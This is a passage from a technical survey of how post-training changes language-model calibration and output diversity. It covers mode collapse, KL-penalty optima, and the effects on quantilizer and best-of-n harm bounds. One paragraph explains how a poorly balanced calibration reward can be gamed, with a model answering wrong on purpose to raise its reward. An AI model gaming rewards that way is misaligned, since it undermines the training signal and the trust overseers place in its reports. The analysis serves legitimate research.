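That proviso explains the result on written reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of the form "whenever confidence is 70%, lower it" would reduce its loss. To make such an adjustment, the model must shift probability from the first token on, so it needs some estimate of its final answer before it starts writing. This is easy when the question asks for a capital city, but the answer to a long calculation may depend on steps the model has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this idea by training small add-ons to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. It is plausible, but still an assumption, that models learn these adjustments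 in pretraining when they are easy to learn.

A KL penalty reduces the effect of a reward but doesn't remove it. In the example with A and B, suppose the reference model is calibrated and gives A a probability of 0.7. The average rewards differ by 0.4, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, about 55, which raises A's probability to 0.992. At β = 1 it rises only to 0.78.

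### Can further training restore calibration?

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the most direct comparison of training methods. They trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model in three ways on the same data and averaged the results over seven tasks. For tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

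| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO lowered the ECE somewhat here, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. But the released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence about repairing calibration than about whether post-training damages it. The training data also covered all seven tasks and the yes/no questions, so the repair may be weaker on unfamiliar tasks.

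On trivia questions, the released model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it was between 0.1 and 0.9 on only about 6% of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the share between 0.1 and 0.9 was about 82%.

Other researchers change the reward instead. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence c after its answer. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

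z − (c − z)².

The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly. In the paper's experiments, training with this reward improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

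If the two terms are poorly balanced, the reward can favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. For example, if a correct answer earned only 0.5, an honest attempt with p = 0.3 would average −0.06, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies which rewards can be gamed in this way and notes that earlier experiments with gameable rewards gave no concrete evidence of gaming on practical datasets.

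Training can also stall because GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group. If a model states 95% every time, the group contains no lower-confidence answer that could earn a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines this dependence on the confidence values a model already produces. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from a deterministic output of the network instead of sampling a number, so gradient descent can train it directly. It reports the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compares on mathematics and code. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. Their method separates the two objectives and matches GRPO's accuracy.

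Even when the Brier reward works perfectly, it calibrates only the stated confidence. In the example with A and B, answering A and stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while answering B and stating 30% earns 0.09. The best policy therefore answers A 100% of the time and states 70% confidence, so the stated confidence is calibrated but the answer frequency is not.

A different reward can calibrate the answer frequencies themselves. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes sampling an option and giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability the model gave that option. Suppose A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model gives A probability x. The average reward is then 0.7 − x for choosing A and 0.3 − (1 − x) for choosing B. Both are zero at x = 0.7, so the average update is zero there too. The average update follows half the gradient of the Brier score.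 *SanSi* tested such a reward on a model that chooses from a list of options. In each of three runs, the model's ECE was lower than with a supervised loss, for example 0.071 against 0.100, at similar accuracy. The method needs the probability of each option, which is easy to obtain when the model chooses from a short list but, as noted earlier, impossible to compute when it reasons at length before answering.

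### What a base distribution loses

All these repairs are meant to match the model's probabilities to correctness, but a designer who wants a base model that imitates people needs the frequencies of human text, which may differ. Suppose 30% of written answers to some question repeat a popular misconception. A pretrained model that matches its corpus gives the misconception a probability of 0.3, while a model calibrated to the truth gives it almost zero. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect pretrained models to look miscalibrated on a test built from common misconceptions. The supervised repair by Xie and colleagues does not restore human frequencies either, because for mathematics and trivia it trained the model on its own correct answers.

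When a pretrained model gives a continuation a probability of one in a thousand, that number estimates how often its corpus would continue that way in similar contexts. After reward training, the model's probability is still exactly how often the system will draw the continuation at temperature 1 without truncation. But it no longer estimates how often people would write that continuation, because it combines the reference model's probability with whatever the reward favoured. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of this loss, with RLHF models becoming worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents.

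The change matters for a cost bound if the designer estimates the base's cost from human records. Suppose customer-service staff sent a harmful reply once in a thousand cases, but reward training has raised the base's rate to one in 50. With q = 0.1, the limit on harmful replies is then 20%, not the 1% that the records suggest. (Whether resemblance to people is what makes a base safe is a separate question.)

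Pretrained models' probability estimates are less accurate than their low expected calibration error (ECE) suggests, particularly for rare outputs. If a bin holds a tenth of the predictions, and the model gives a probability of 0.001 where the true frequency is 0.005, the model is wrong by a factor of five but the bin adds only 0.0004 to the ECE.

A model that is calibrated on single tokens can still produce 1,000-token answers that grow unlike anything in the corpus. In pretraining, it predicts each token from the preceding corpus text, but in use it continues its own text, including any errors. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that the average surprise of a model's own tokens starts level with its log loss on real text, then rises as the generation gets longer.

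*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that calibrated rewards turn training with a KL penalty into a Bayesian update of the reference model. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is correct, and the penalty's weight β is 1, the optimum is the reference distribution conditional on the answer being correct. No answer's probability then grows by a factor of more than 1 divided by the reference model's accuracy, so if the reference model is right half the time, no answer becomes more than twice as likely. The result requires accurate probabilities of correctness for every answer, including rare ones.

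### Why a higher temperature does not bring the base back

RLHF can do more than lower the temperature of the original distribution, although the repair in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment might suggest that this is all it does. The four replies to a customer's complaint show why. The third column gives the optimum of training with a KL penalty at β = 2.

| Reply | Base | After reward training | The same at T = 2.5 | The same at very high T |
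|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Partial refund | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Apology | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Link to help page | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Suppose a full refund is the right reply to 44% of such complaints. At T = 2.5 the model's confidence in its top answer is then perfectly calibrated, and an ECE computed from top answers is zero. But the full refund is still 4.4 times as likely as in the base, and if it carries the hidden cost of 50, the expected cost is 22 instead of 5. No positive temperature can lower the full refund's probability below 0.25, because temperature doesn't change the order of the options and the full refund stays the most likely one. Recovering the base distribution requires either dividing each probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling, which requires the reward of every reply, or going back to the reference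 model.

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places. The method improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. But it too leaves the ranking of the candidate tokens unchanged at each step.

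A temperature of 2.5 is also suitable only for measuring confidence among a few options. Over a full vocabulary, high temperatures can move most of the probability into the tail, as the earlier example with 100,000 rare tokens showed, and the text would be gibberish. A developer would therefore apply the correction when reporting confidence but still sample text at the usual temperature, so the text would still come from the uncorrected post-trained distribution.

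## How much variety does post-training remove, and why?

Post-training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city, and it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile", though thousands of other cities would also have been acceptable. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of many possible answers. Mode collapse directly affects quantilizers and best-of-n, because both can only choose among the answers that the base distribution produces.

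### What counts as collapse

A drop in variety is not always a loss. A pretrained model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, off topic or garbled, and training that removes those answers makes the rest look more alike. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore measure two quantities. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to the set V of acceptable answers. Diversity is

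e^H / |V|,

where |V| is the number of acceptable answers and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over them, rescaled to sum to one. The numerator is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

Suppose a question has four acceptable answers. A pretrained model gives each of them a probability of 0.15 and spreads the other 0.40 over nonsense, so its validity is 0.60 and its diversity is 1. A tuned model that gives each answer 0.25 produces fewer different texts, but its validity is 1 and its diversity is still 1. Another tuned model has collapsed, unlike the first two, because it gives one answer 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its validity is also 1, but its effective number of answers is 1.18 out of four, a diversity of 0.30.

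Low entropy per token does not imply collapse. If each token has effectively 1.2 continuations, a 100-token answer still has 1.2^100, or about 80 million, effective versions. Those versions may all mean the same thing or may conflict, and we can't tell which from token probabilities alone.

### Losses at each stage of training

The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a copy of the network after every training stage. Three lines of models descend from the same pretrained network:

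- The Think models first learned from about 2.3 million reasoning texts written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- The Instruct models went through the same three stages with different data. Their fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed.
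- The six RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and contested questions of value. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 and discarded any reasoning text. Their main measure was the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers. They also counted distinct phrases, checked how often answers contradicted each other and estimated the effective number of different answers. The table gives the change in the main measure at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's value, averaged over the tasks.

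| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

For RL-Zero, the median was 94% and the lowest was 71%. Therefore, reinforcement learning by itself removed little variety from these models, and the largest losses came from supervised fine-tuning.

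Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of the pretrained model's variety. Training on the broader data recovered about two fifths of the lost variety, leaving Instruct with a 38% loss. Nobody measured what the same data would have done to the pretrained model. The Think and Instruct lines also differ in whether the model reasons before answering, so Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning separately by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school mathematics and 32% on one set of programming tasks, but variety did not return, so the narrowing is in the weights.

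The narrowing is also in meaning rather than wording. In story writing, the Think model's phrase count rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling much the same story in different words. Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and on grade-school mathematics it ended at 1.3.

These figures compare sampled distributions, so they reflect the decoding settings as well as the models. The developers recommend temperature 1 for the pretrained model, and its output would probably be even more varied at that setting.

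### How much of the loss is bad answers?

Lake and colleagues argue that most of the apparent loss of variety is harmless. In their analysis, alignment suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer answers, each covering what the pretrained model would have spread across several. They found little evidence that useful information disappears.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation by repeating their measurement on correct answers only, for the six tasks with checkable answers. If the drop came entirely from removing errors, it would vanish among correct answers. On the programming tasks in HumanEval, less than 10% of the drop remained, compared with 38% on those in MBPP. The share remaining was 57–64% in mathematics and 83% in following precise formatting instructions. Lake and colleagues' explanation is therefore nearly sufficient for some tasks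 but clearly insufficient for others.

Post-training also brought large gains in quality. A judge model preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept almost all their variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. They solved 50–61% of the grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

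Contested questions have no subset of correct answers to check. The Think models lost 78% of their variety on PRISM, which collects conversations about disputed values. That figure measures how far apart responses are in meaning, so it is only a reason for concern and can't be used to identify which views disappeared, if any did.

Lake and colleagues also argue that one long answer now contains the points of several short ones. That is reassuring for someone who reads a single answer, but a program that draws ten answers to choose among them gains nothing if all ten make the same points.

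### Fewer branches at each token

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing one token at a time. Their branching factor is

B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the whole answer and N its length in tokens. It is the effective number of choices per token. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, post-training typically divided the branching factor by between 2 and 5. At the start of an answer the fall could be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2.

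Here too, the post-training stage that removed the most variety differed between models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion version, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 15% and DPO by 26%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the fall in variety comes in the first few words because post-training mainly steers the model towards openings, such as "Sure", that lead into predictable text the pretrained model could already write. To test this, they had a pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the answers, with a small tuned model supplying one word wherever the large model was unsure. Most of the supplied words came early, and the branching factor then dropped. The chat template probably has a similar effect, since Yun and colleagues found more variety without it.

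When only a few tokens are plausible at each step, decoding settings have less effect on the output. The table shows accuracy on science and mathematics exam questions, where models reason in writing before they answer.

| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 (%) | Accuracy at T = 1, no truncation (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, pretrained | 78.0 | 63.5 | 19 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 75.9 | 3 |
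| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 54.0 | 37.0 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 50.5 | 20 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that decoding settings barely affect tuned models. This holds for the large tuned model, but the small one lost a fifth of its accuracy.

Stable accuracy is also weak evidence that the density ratio is small. If the top token always has probability 0.97, sharper settings can raise the ratio to at most 1.03 per token, but to as much as about 10^13 over 1,000 tokens.

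A higher temperature also cannot simply restore the lost variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a version of this, and a small example illustrates it. Suppose that each token is a fixed fraction ρ as likely as the one ranked above it, and that only the top two are acceptable. The unacceptable tokens then have total probability ρ². Temperature can change ρ, but keeping the unacceptable share at 1% requires ρ = 0.1, which makes the first acceptable token ten times as likely as the second. An answer with ten such choices has 1,024 acceptable versions, but the effective number is only 21.

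In experiments, variety depended partly on where the sampler cut off the model's ranked list of tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, keeping exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones could restore full variety, because the model ranked the valid tokens first. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p could not place the cut-off there. In open-ended writing, even an ideal cut-off failed because acceptable and unacceptable tokens were mixed far down the list. The experiments do not establish how much of this was already present before post-training.

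### Default answers and answers on request

The measurements so far cover what a model writes when the prompt doesn't ask for anything unusual. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use the term "default collapse" for cases where ordinary prompts nearly always produce one perspective. They distinguish this from a loss of steerability, where the model no longer adopts another perspective even on request. The distinction matters because widening the base distribution by rewording the prompt relies on steerability.

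One study used questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values. It covered six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism. The study fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each pair, then tested them on questions left out of the training, including some from subject areas absent from the fine-tuning data.

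Default collapse came fast, with the models choosing the trained side on nearly all the test questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more gradually. At first the models could follow an instruction to answer from either side, but as training went on they increasingly gave the trained side's answer whatever the instruction was. DPO and reinforcement learning had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. This loss came later in free writing, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

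When Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two actions expressed a given value, the models usually failed on the same questions where steering had failed, so they were mostly not refusing to be steered. Further training on this recognition task alone restored much of the steerability and left their default behavior mostly unchanged. Because the experiment used deliberately one-sided training, it demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate the size of the effect in commercial models.

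### Why training narrows the distribution

In principle, supervised fine-tuning should not drop anything in its data. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, which grows without limit as the model's probability for some part of the data approaches zero. But the model copies the variety of its examples, and there is little to copy if two related teacher models wrote them all. Karouzos and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the 62% loss.

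Reward training needs a different explanation. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the optimum of training with a KL penalty, whose formula appeared earlier. For two answers, the normalising constant cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better one becomes e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as the other. A gap of 0.1 could easily be noise in the reward model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer keeps a probability above zero. But an answer with a probability of 10^−43 meets that condition and would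 almost never be sampled.

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever β is. Two correct solutions with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 keep their nine-to-one ratio. Rewarding every correct answer equally therefore doesn't reduce the imbalance between common and rare ones, and it shouldn't increase it either, at least at the optimum.

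Others attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a KL divergence that allows the model to miss parts of the target distribution, so it concentrates on some high-probability regions and neglects the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a flexible enough network can match its target under either direction, and that the usual target is already narrow. The two accounts are compatible if training stops before reaching the optimum, as it generally does.

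### A preference for typical text

Reward models can add a further push, because they learn from human judgements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no more useful. They write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α · log ref(y),

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Substituting this into the KL-penalised optimum gives a distribution proportional to

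ref(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful answers, this is the power distribution with exponent γ. When α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, γ is 3, so a 9-to-1 probability ratio in the reference model becomes 729 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is positive by comparing helpfulness ratings with probabilities under two pretrained models, using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. They estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, both far from zero. The size of the exponent is less certain, because they fitted α to log probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, the α in the formula is 200 times smaller for a 200-token answer, and at β = 0.1 the exponent would be about 1.03 instead of 6.7. The bias seems real, but it may explain only a modest part of the collapse.

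### Popular answers receive larger updates

Equal rewards preserve the reference model's ratios only at the optimum of a penalised objective. Many developers now train without a KL penalty, as the Olmo 3 developers did, and then the path of training matters. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that has one adjustable score for each complete answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Training that climbs the average reward changes the score of answer i in proportion to pᵢ·aᵢ, where pᵢ is the answer's current probability and aᵢ is its reward minus the average reward. So

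d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

An answer's own probability multiplies its update. Of two equally good answers, the more common one grows faster.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, a wrong answer has 0.5, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When training has reduced the wrong answer to 0.01, the correct answers have probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.17. A KL-penalised optimum that also gave the wrong answer 0.01 would have kept the original ratio of three to two, with the correct answers at about 0.59 and 0.40.

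Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable under this objective and saying that regularisation does not prevent it. A KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum is the one just described. In the example, the drift also slows as the wrong answer disappears, because both advantages shrink towards zero. And a real network has no separate score for each answer. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also blames the update rule, and proposes one that gives any action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

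The Olmo 3 results are more consistent with a slow loss of variety than an inevitable one. The RL-Zero models, which were trained without a penalty, kept 93% of their variety. But on grade-school mathematics, the reinforcement learning stage for Instruct removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety, so the loss can be large when one style of solution already dominates.

### Models can also be too varied

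Low variety is a fault only relative to some target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the variety of human answers as the target. It measures variety by the collision probability, which is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution p, this is C(p) = Σ p(y)². The paper also uses a softer version that counts similar answers as partial matches. The ratio R divides the model's collision probability by the human population's. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it offers more.

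One study compared the variety in four small tuned models' answers with the variety in people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means the model's answers were more uniform than people's. On programming problems, the same models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one was more varied than the human programmers. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides, and with enough survey data all four models came close to 1.

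The human and model collision probabilities (the chance that two independent answers match) can differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. Fine-tuning on human answers minimises this divergence, so a model that gets close to the minimum can't be badly wrong about variety. But a model can match human variety and still favour the wrong answers. If people give the right answer with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, a model that swaps those probabilities has the same collision probability.

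This is encouraging for a designer who wants a base distribution that imitates people. Supervised training has no built-in tendency to collapse if there are enough examples and they are a fair sample of what people write. The Think models' examples were not written by people and came from few sources.

### Remedies in prompting

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change at inference time can by itself repair the loss, but the only such change they tested was removing reasoning. Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, this method raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times that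 of a direct request, and in one comparison it recovered about 67% of the pretrained model's diversity. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the US states this way, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus.

Asking a model to state probabilities with its answers may not be what increases variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this method with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities.

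Either kind of list changes the base distribution. The model generates the fifth joke with the first four in its context, so the jokes are not independent draws, and a drawback measured on single jokes might not apply to jokes in a list.

### Remedies in training

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. They pick z, the good answer that is most likely under the reference model, and give every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

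r(z) + β · (log ref(z) − log ref(y)).

In the KL-penalised optimum, the last term cancels ref(y), so every good answer has the same probability. In the paper's experiments, this improved diversity without lowering quality.

The modified reward produces a larger density ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces one good answer with probability 0.5, another with probability one in a million, and otherwise bad ones. If training removes the bad answers and rewards both good ones equally, each becomes about twice as likely. With the modified reward, each has probability 0.5, so the rare answer becomes 500,000 times as likely as it was. If that answer carries a harm that the reward omits, the expected harm from it rises by the same factor. When the reference model's probabilities for good answers are very uneven, training cannot both make those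 answers equally likely and keep a tight bound on expected harm relative to the reference model.

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appeared in the group, which cancels the advantage of common answers. In their simplified learner, each answer's probability then ends up proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training ended up in one region, while the corrected version found all four. Proportional probabilities are a drawback for text because bad answers far outnumber good ones. A million poor answers with a reward of 0.01 each would together get more probability than a hundred excellent ones with a reward of 1 each.

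*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to answer differently depending on its numbered role, which the system message assigns with a line such as "You are role 3". Without a role number, the model answers normally. In training, an answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the other roles' answers, but only if it passes a quality threshold taken from the original model's answers. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training.

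Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear, then maximise reward under that constraint. In theory, the solution is the ordinary KL-penalised optimum with each perspective's total share changed and the relative probabilities of answers within each perspective left as they were. If the ordinary optimum expresses a perspective in 2% of its answers and the constraint raises that share to 50%, every answer that expresses it becomes 25 times as likely, and its density ratio against the reference model also rises 25-fold.

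### Selecting from a narrow base

If one answer has probability 0.95, ten independent draws will all give that answer with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. In those cases, best-of-10 returns that answer whatever score the scoring model gives it.

If every other answer scores higher than the common one, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks those answers first, but together they hold only 0.05 of the probability. The top tenth therefore consists of all of them plus another 0.05 from the common answer. Dividing by 0.1 gives the common answer a probability of 0.5 and the others a combined 0.5. Each of the other answers is now ten times as likely, the largest increase the bound allows, but the quantilizer still returns the lowest-scoring answer half the time.

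The table shows the same calculation for other degrees of collapse. The last column gives the smallest cost multiple, 1/q, at which a quantilizer never returns the common answer.

| Probability of the common answer | Best-of-10 returns another answer (%) | 0.1-quantilizer returns another answer (%) | Cost multiple needed to avoid the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.9 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 89 | 100 | 5 |
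| 0.95 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

When the common answer has probability 0.95, a multiple of 20 is only enough to exclude that answer. The quantilizer then draws from all the other answers, good and mediocre, in their original proportions. Restricting it to the best tenth of them requires q = 0.005, which loosens the bound to 200. When the common answer has probability 0.50, the same selection requires a multiple of only 20.

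If the common answer scores highest instead, the 0.1-quantilizer always returns it. Its density ratio is 1/0.95, so expected harm can rise by at most about 5%, well below the theorem's tenfold bound. A collapsed base is therefore fairly safe to select from when its usual answer is harmless and the scoring model ranks that answer highest. The full tenfold increase occurs when the rare answers are harmful and the scoring model ranks them highest. If the common answer is harmful, selection offers little protection because most of the draws are harmful.

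Karouzos and colleagues found that selecting among several answers helped less after post-training. On grade-school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24% but the Think model's by only 0.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, since it already solved 93% of the problems on the first attempt, against 56% for the pretrained model. With 16 attempts, every model found a correct answer to 94–97% of the problems. On HumanEval, Think solved more tasks than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that a similar pattern is frequent in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where success on a single attempt improves but success over many attempts gets worse.

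On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, taking the most common of a model's sampled answers lowered every model's accuracy. When a model usually answers with the misconception, voting among its samples makes that answer even more likely.

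## What happens when each training round is anchored to the previous tuned model?

A KL penalty keeps a model close to a reference model, so its effect depends on which reference the developer chooses. The simplest choice is a fixed reference, a copy frozen before training and kept until the end. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) describes this as the near-universal practice in preference training, where the frozen copy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Other developers use a moving reference, which they replace with a more recent copy as training proceeds. This restrains the model between replacements, but each new stretch of training starts from wherever the last one ended.

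### Reference resets in named training runs

DeepSeek's first reasoning models, R1-Zero and its successor R1, had a moving reference. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, which implies 25 replacements before the last step, though the report doesn't give a count. By the end, the penalty was keeping R1-Zero close to a model that had already been through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

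R1 went through four stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, reinforcement learning, more supervised fine-tuning on a broader mix of text, and more reinforcement learning. The first reinforcement learning stage used the same coefficient and 400-step schedule as R1-Zero. The second lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the earlier settings. If those included the 400-step schedule, the reference changed four more times during that stage.

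In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reset the reference when they judged it necessary. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β = 0.0001 and tracked its validation scores. When the scores fell or stopped improving, they made a recent copy of the model the new reference and cleared the optimizer's state, the running record of past updates that shapes the next one. Training took eight runs.

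| Run | What the team changed | How the run went |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started with four kinds of task | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Reset the reference, kept all other settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | The model began repeating answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised answers that did not end properly | Gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Drew 32 answers per question instead of 16, reset the reference twice | Scores and answer length rose |
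| 8 | Allowed longer answers, went back to 16 per question | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The account of the runs mentions three resets, though the report also describes resetting as something the team did throughout training.

The size of the KL divergence can also trigger a reset. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained models to reason in the user's language instead of English. They made the current model the new reference whenever the KL term exceeded 0.2, with β set to 0.001. If 0.2 is an average per token, as is usual with GRPO, the model could be about 200 nats from its reference over a 1,000-token answer at each reset.

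Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, use no penalty at all. According to *Scaling Up RL*, the reports on DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork's reasoning models argue for this because a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. The NVIDIA team replies that this argument mostly applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their own model could already reason in writing when they started, and they found that a small penalty kept its answers varied and its training stable. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, also needed a small penalty to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights.

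### Reasons for resetting, and the measured gains

With a fixed reference, the penalty pulls harder as the model moves away, until it cancels the push from the reward. Training then stalls, even if the model could still reach answers with a higher reward. Replacing the reference with the current model resets the divergence to zero, so the reward can move the model again. The NVIDIA team resets the reference because it saw the KL term dominate the loss while the updates shrank. In Wang and colleagues' work, the original reference slowed the change they wanted, since a model that reasons in Thai is necessarily far from one that reasons in English.

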